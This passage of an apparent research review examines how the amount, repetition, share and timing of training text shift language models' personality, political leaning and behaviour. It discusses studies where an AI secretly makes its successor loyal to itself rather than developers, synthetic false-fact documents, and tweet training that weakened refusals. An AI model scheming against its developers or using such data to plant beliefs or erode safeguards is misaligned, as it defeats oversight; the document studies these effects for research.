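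Personality doesn't explain the weakest models' results well either. The Health Advisor, the Cultural Scholar and the Scientific Scholar had the three lowest scores in every MMLU field, but the Health Advisor had the highest conscientiousness score and the Cultural Scholar had the lowest. Ordinary forgetting is a simpler explanation, since the models were trained on narrow text without replay. It doesn't explain why these three lost the most, though.

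### Imperatives, vocabulary and sentence length

Wang and colleagues propose that specific features of the text produce specific traits. They measured five features in a 200,000-token sample of each variant's training text and predicted which trait each would affect. Commands such as "Fix the syntax error" should make a model more extraverted, for example, and long sentences should make it more conscientious. The correlations below, calculated from their published tables for the 11 variants, test these predictions:

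| Feature of the text | Trait | Predicted direction | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sentences that are commands | Extraversion | positive | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Openness | positive | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | Conscientiousness | positive | 0.34 |
| Variation in emotional tone | Neuroticism | positive | −0.32 |
| Impersonal rather than personal pronouns | Agreeableness | negative | −0.09 |

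None of the correlations is close to the 0.60 needed for significance with 11 models, and three have the wrong sign. Wang and colleagues do not report these correlations. They discuss selected variants and combine features to explain the exceptions.

The Scientific Mathematician, for instance, has by far the most commands in its text (12.1% of sentences) but an extraversion score of only 2.99. They suggest that mathematicians' habit of writing "we" made the model agreeable instead, and call the result a "polite lecturer". The Technical Communicator's text is also full of personal pronouns, but its agreeableness score is low, which they attribute to the frustrated tone of technical forums. If that were the reason, the Business Advisor should be disagreeable too, because its text has almost the same use of pronouns and a similar variation in tone. Yet its agreeableness score is 3.08, the third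 highest among the variants. With five features and 11 models, it is easy to find a combination of features that fits any single case afterwards.

The many commands in the mathematics text may have a more ordinary cause, because one of its two corpora, DM Mathematics, seems to consist of exercises. Wang and colleagues describe it as mathematics papers, but Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), who assembled the Pile, describe it as a collection of problems in algebra, arithmetic, calculus and similar topics. Exercises contain many instructions to solve or calculate something. They also tend to be short and repetitive, which would fit this sample's limited vocabulary and short sentences. They are not a good example of how mathematicians address their readers.

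### What the equal-size limit controlled

The equal-size limit ruled out unequal repetition as a cause of the differences between the models, but it left other possible causes in place.

The limit applied to each corpus, and most variants used two or three corpora. Wang and colleagues say that the data volume was equal across variants. But if each corpus contributed its full 68.6 million tokens, the Business Advisor trained on 206 million tokens and the Legal Analyst on a third of that. It's unclear from the paper which is correct.

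The samples also covered very different shares of their sources. Wang and colleagues used all of Gutenberg as their smallest corpus, but it can be the smallest only in their own copy. In the Pile, Gutenberg holds 10.88 gibibytes, roughly 3 billion tokens, and six of their other 11 corpora are smaller. At the Pile's average book length, 68.6 million tokens would be roughly 600 or 700 complete books. The same number of tokens is well under 1% of the Pile's biomedical papers, and random sampling in sequences of 512 tokens would give about 134,000 short passages, nearly all from different papers. The Gutenberg model would then train on complete books by a few hundred authors, and the biomedical model on short extracts from many more.

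Because each model made exactly one pass, the study can't show whether more exposure strengthens a trait. Testing this would require training on the same corpus for different numbers of passes, for example 1, 4 and 16, with several random seeds at each count. Detecting a change of 0.1 in a score would also require about 1,600 independent answers per trait, eight times as many as the questionnaire provides. Rewording the statements and reordering the options could supply some of these answers, and would also show whether a change in score persists when the format changes.

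## Do more passes or a larger share strengthen a political leaning or a value?

The text a model trains on can shift its political leaning and its choices in moral dilemmas, sometimes after a single pass. It is much less clear whether further passes strengthen the shift, because none of the experiments below varied only the number of passes. In the closest experiment, more passes and more partisan text didn't make a model steadily more partisan. Researchers have tested more carefully how much of the training data the text makes up and when it appears in training, but mostly for non-political traits.

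### Four kinds of dose

A developer can increase a model's exposure to an opinion by adding different documents that express it, making more passes over the same ones, or raising their share of the mixture. Documents placed near the end of training usually have more influence on the final model.

Changing the number of passes over a corpus usually changes its share of the training data too, but the two can be separated. For example, in two runs of the same length and with the same share of opinionated text, one model could train on 100 million different tokens of that text once, and the other on 20 million tokens five times. Comparing the two models would show whether repeating an opinion has the same effect as adding new documents that express it.

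The first few repeats lower validation loss nearly as much as new text would, but the same may not hold for a leaning. If models learn a leaning the way they learn other general patterns, they may pick up most of it in the early passes.

### Partisan news and Reddit posts

The best-known experiment on politics is now mostly of historical interest. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora, one for each combination of source (news sites or Reddit) and leaning (left, center or right). The Reddit corpora contained 800,000 to 950,000 short posts, or about 33 million to 47 million tokens, and training lasted up to 20 passes.

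The experimenters measured political leaning with the political compass test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements and gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Negative scores mean left-wing on economics and liberal on social issues. RoBERTa can't generate replies, so the experimenters had it fill in a missing word in a sentence about whether it agreed with each statement, and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

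Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which changed RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 for Reddit and 0.64 for news, but opposite shifts apparently cancel in these averages. Otherwise, the 6-point shift alone would bring the Reddit average across three corpora to at least 2.

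Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more passes to test whether this could produce an extremely partisan model. Its economic scores stayed near the centre, and its social scores changed somewhat but didn't approach the extremes of −10 or 10. This makes a steady drift to the extremes unlikely, but a smaller effect of repetition is still possible. Feng and colleagues describe the results for corpus size and passes together, so the effect of each is unclear. RoBERTa also trains on different masked words in each pass, unlike current models.

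They also divided the corpora at January 20, 2017, when Donald Trump became president, and most models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre. They attribute this to growing polarization. But the later parts of the Reddit corpora also had more posts than the earlier parts, more than twice as many in the left-leaning corpus and about 1.5 times as many in the right-leaning one, so the amount of text may have contributed.

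The leanings carried over slightly to hate speech detection. After the same training on this task, the model adapted to left-leaning Reddit scored 89.8 on posts targeting Black people and 85.1 on posts targeting white people. The model adapted to right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0 and 86.9. This suggests that the corpora affected more than just questionnaire answers, though the two models differ by less than 2 points on each group.

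### One pass over two encyclopedias

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) simulated five-turn debates about the compass statements to measure how models respond to people who argue with them. Users with left-wing or right-wing values defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because it extends the power of the state. Other language models judged whether the model accepted the user's argument by the end.

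The experimenters took political articles on 52,304 subjects from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok. They trained separate copies of two Qwen3 models on each set for one pass, about 165 million tokens for the smaller model and 172 million for the larger. The table shows how much more often the models accepted arguments from left-wing than from right-wing users, in percentage points and after adjustment for other differences:

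| Model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| After Wikipedia | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| After Grokipedia | −1.2 | 0.1 |

Training on Grokipedia removed the gap at both sizes. It didn't clearly reverse the gap, because −1.2 is within the margin of error of zero. In the Wikipedia models, which serve as a control, further training on political articles reduced the gap somewhat, but far less than the Grokipedia text did.

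Elbouanani and colleagues' comparison has two weaknesses. They matched the articles by subject but give only one token count for each model size, so it isn't clear whether the two encyclopedias supplied equal amounts of text. They also report only gaps and relative rates for the adapted models. If Grokipedia made a model less willing to accept anyone's argument, that would also shrink the gap.

The experiment varied the source of the text but not the number of passes or the text's share of the training data. It shows that one pass can be enough to change a leaning in a model that already works as an assistant, but it doesn't show what more passes would add.

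### What post-training does to a political leaning

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it on sample conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. This post-training has its own effect on political leaning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the base and instruction-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B using questions from two US election surveys. The base models were mostly near the political centre, and all three instruction-trained versions were close to the position of a strong Democrat.

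A base model may score near the centre even if pretraining gave it opinions. Base models often answer multiple-choice surveys almost at random, as the census and personality tests showed, and random answers would average out near the centre.

Some evidence suggests that opinions in the training text carry over to the model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in models' training text and the models' own stances across eight policy issues. With only eight data points, the 95% range runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. This result is compatible with post-training moving a model to the left overall, because the text could still influence which issues the model is most left-wing on. But the correlation doesn't show what would happen if a developer raised the share of one stance.

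A leaning can also persist inside a model when its answers look neutral. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that separates Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing activity along this direction changed what the model wrote.

In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), similar changes made a base model's text partisan, but the instruction-trained version still wrote balanced text. *The Neutral Mask* takes this as a sign that post-training keeps the partisan structure and only stops it from affecting the text. One part of the evidence is weak. A partisan score moved equally in both models, but that score depends only on the direction of the change, not on what the models wrote. Tam's result is better evidence that a usable partisan direction can survive post-training.

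### Documents about how AI systems behave

The most careful work on the share and position of documents concerns a different trait, how a model acts when told it is an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents, such as news stories, papers and film summaries, about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

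The test poses a dilemma and offers two actions. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to its own. The documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
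| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 9% is large, and it extended to situations that the documents didn't cover. The evidence for a harmful effect is much weaker. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may only mean that the model became less able to tell the options apart. There was also no rise on the other questions.

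Very little of this came from repetition. Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens of documents, split roughly evenly between the two kinds, and each model read about 5.5 billion tokens. That suggests each model made about one pass over its documents, with thousands of different documents for each situation.

They also tried adding the documents later. One model got 500 million tokens of them in the last 50 billion tokens of training, again at a weight of about 1%. Another got the same 500 million tokens afterwards, in a short stage of continued pretraining where they made up half of the text. In base models, later documents had a larger effect. After post-training, the model with well-behaved AI documents throughout training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. The model with documents only in the final stage did nearly as well, at 15.2%, with about a tenth as many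 synthetic tokens.

This is a promising result for continued pretraining, but it doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the final-stage model also differed from the first in the number of documents and their share of the mixture. Both designs lowered the average score on seven general tests, from 0.49 without the documents to 0.45 with them throughout and 0.47 with them only at the end.

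Much of the benefit survived post-training. After the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Without that instruction, post-training slightly raised the second model's rate of misaligned choices. The experimenters think this is because the post-training examples concerned other risks, such as toxic language.

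Bad behaviour was less persistent. After post-training, the model trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Only some of the models given such documents later in training stayed worse. More training on documents that show a trait before post-training therefore doesn't guarantee more of that trait afterwards, and can lead to less.

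### A million tokens of tweets

Training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. Some researchers call this weird generalization, after a 2025 paper by Betley, Cocola and colleagues. An experiment with tweets shows that a small amount of text can be enough to cause it.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1.22 million tokens of tweets for three passes, followed by brief instruction tuning. They called tweets "junk" if they were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, replies and reposts. The control tweets were longer than 100 tokens and had none. The experimenters kept the corpus size and the number of passes fixed and changed the share of junk:

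| Share of junk tweets | Accuracy on science questions | Risk score for harmful requests | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training on tweets | 77.2 | 61.4 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 68.6 | 21.8 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 89.0 | 24.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 90.6 | 28.3 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 88.8 | 47.0 | 75.7 |

The last two columns come from multiple-choice questions about how to act in everyday situations. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of junk rose, but the traits changed unevenly. The risk score jumped between 20% and 50% junk and then levelled off, while the psychopathy score fell and then more than doubled. Some of this unevenness may be due to chance, because each mixture has a single score. Training on the control tweets alone raised psychopathy from 2.2 to 39.7. Replacing them all with junk raised it further,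 but by a smaller amount.

The form of the text may explain some of these changes better than the values in it. When Xing and colleagues selected junk by length alone, the risk score was 28.6 points higher than for long tweets. When they selected by popularity alone, the difference was only 6.4 points. Short training texts seem to have weakened the model's refusals regardless of their popularity. Most of the wrong answers to science questions also came from models that no longer reasoned before answering.

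The damage was hard to reverse. Even after the group tuned the model trained only on junk with up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets, its science accuracy remained 17.3 points below the original model's and its risk score remained 17.4 points worse. Training on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text helped less than the instructions.

### Does general text weaken the spillover?

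A few percent of general text can prevent most forgetting in small models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding general text also reduces a narrow corpus's influence on unrelated text. Some of their models had trained on synthetic documents containing false facts about, for example, baking cakes.

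The researchers compared each model's activations on the first five tokens of random web pages before and after this training. They then magnified the average difference and added it to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about baking. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models.

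Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. The training documents all share a theme, so a model can lower its loss by always leaning toward that theme. In two of three models, removing the trace raised the loss on the training documents and lowered it on web text, which fits this explanation.

Next, they kept 40,000 training documents and mixed in between 4,000 and 80,000 general ones. Even 4,000 weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the agents usually couldn't identify the subject. But with only 4,000, the trace in Llama 3.2 1B fell to the level of an untrained model, and its belief in the false facts the documents were meant to teach weakened too. The other two models lost much less. Using fewer training documents also reduced both the trace and the learning.

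Experimenters see these traces when they magnify them, so the results don't show that general text prevents changes in the model's ordinary behavior. A developer who wants a corpus to teach facts without affecting unrelated answers should still try adding general text, and test both the model's recall of the facts and its unrelated answers.

### Traits that exist before the small corpus

A model that has finished pretraining already represents many traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four of them in 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), impoliteness and humour. They had the model write about a character with the trait and one with its opposite, then calculated

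persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations with its opposite

Adding this vector to the model's activations should make the trait stronger in whatever it writes:

new activations = old activations + c × μ × (persona vector / its length)

Here μ is the usual size of the activations, and c sets how strong the change is.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached nearly full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early in pretraining also worked on the finished assistant, even though they pointed in a considerably different direction from the final ones. Post-training weakened the vectors' effect but did not remove it. Training on pairs of better and worse answers caused most of the weakening for evil and sycophancy. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most vectors also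 carried over to the assistant, but early evil vectors had almost no effect on it.

This suggests that a small corpus could strengthen an existing trait more easily than create a new one. It might make a model more sycophantic just by increasing the use of an existing direction, but it might first have to teach the model how jokes work to make it funnier. Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't test this inference. With a usable vector, experimenters can strengthen a trait by changing the activations directly, but this doesn't show how much text would have the same effect.

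The tweet experiment fits this inference, since 1.22 million tokens seem too few to teach a model a new character but might undo some of the restraint from post-training. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on equal amounts of text, one expressing a trait with a strong vector and the other a trait with a weak vector, and compare the changes in their behaviour.

### Which doses researchers have tested

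A dash means that the experiments above didn't vary that dose for that trait.

| Trait | Different documents | Passes | Share of the mixture | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political compass scores | Increased, discussed together with passes | Increased, discussed together with corpus size | – | – |
| Acceptance of left-wing and right-wing arguments | – | – | – | – |
| Choices as an AI assistant | 500 million or 5.5 billion tokens, at different positions | – | 1% or 50%, at different positions | Throughout, near the end or in an added stage |
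| Safety and dark traits after tweets | Rose with the share of junk | – | 0% to 100% | – |
| Traces of false documents | Reduced in one test | – | 33% to 100% | – |

The owner of a small corpus can easily change the number of passes, but the column for it has only one entry, from the 2023 experiment with RoBERTa. The large effects on political arguments and on models' choices when acting as an AI assistant came from roughly one pass over more than 100 million tokens, so they don't show that repeating a much smaller corpus would have the same effect.
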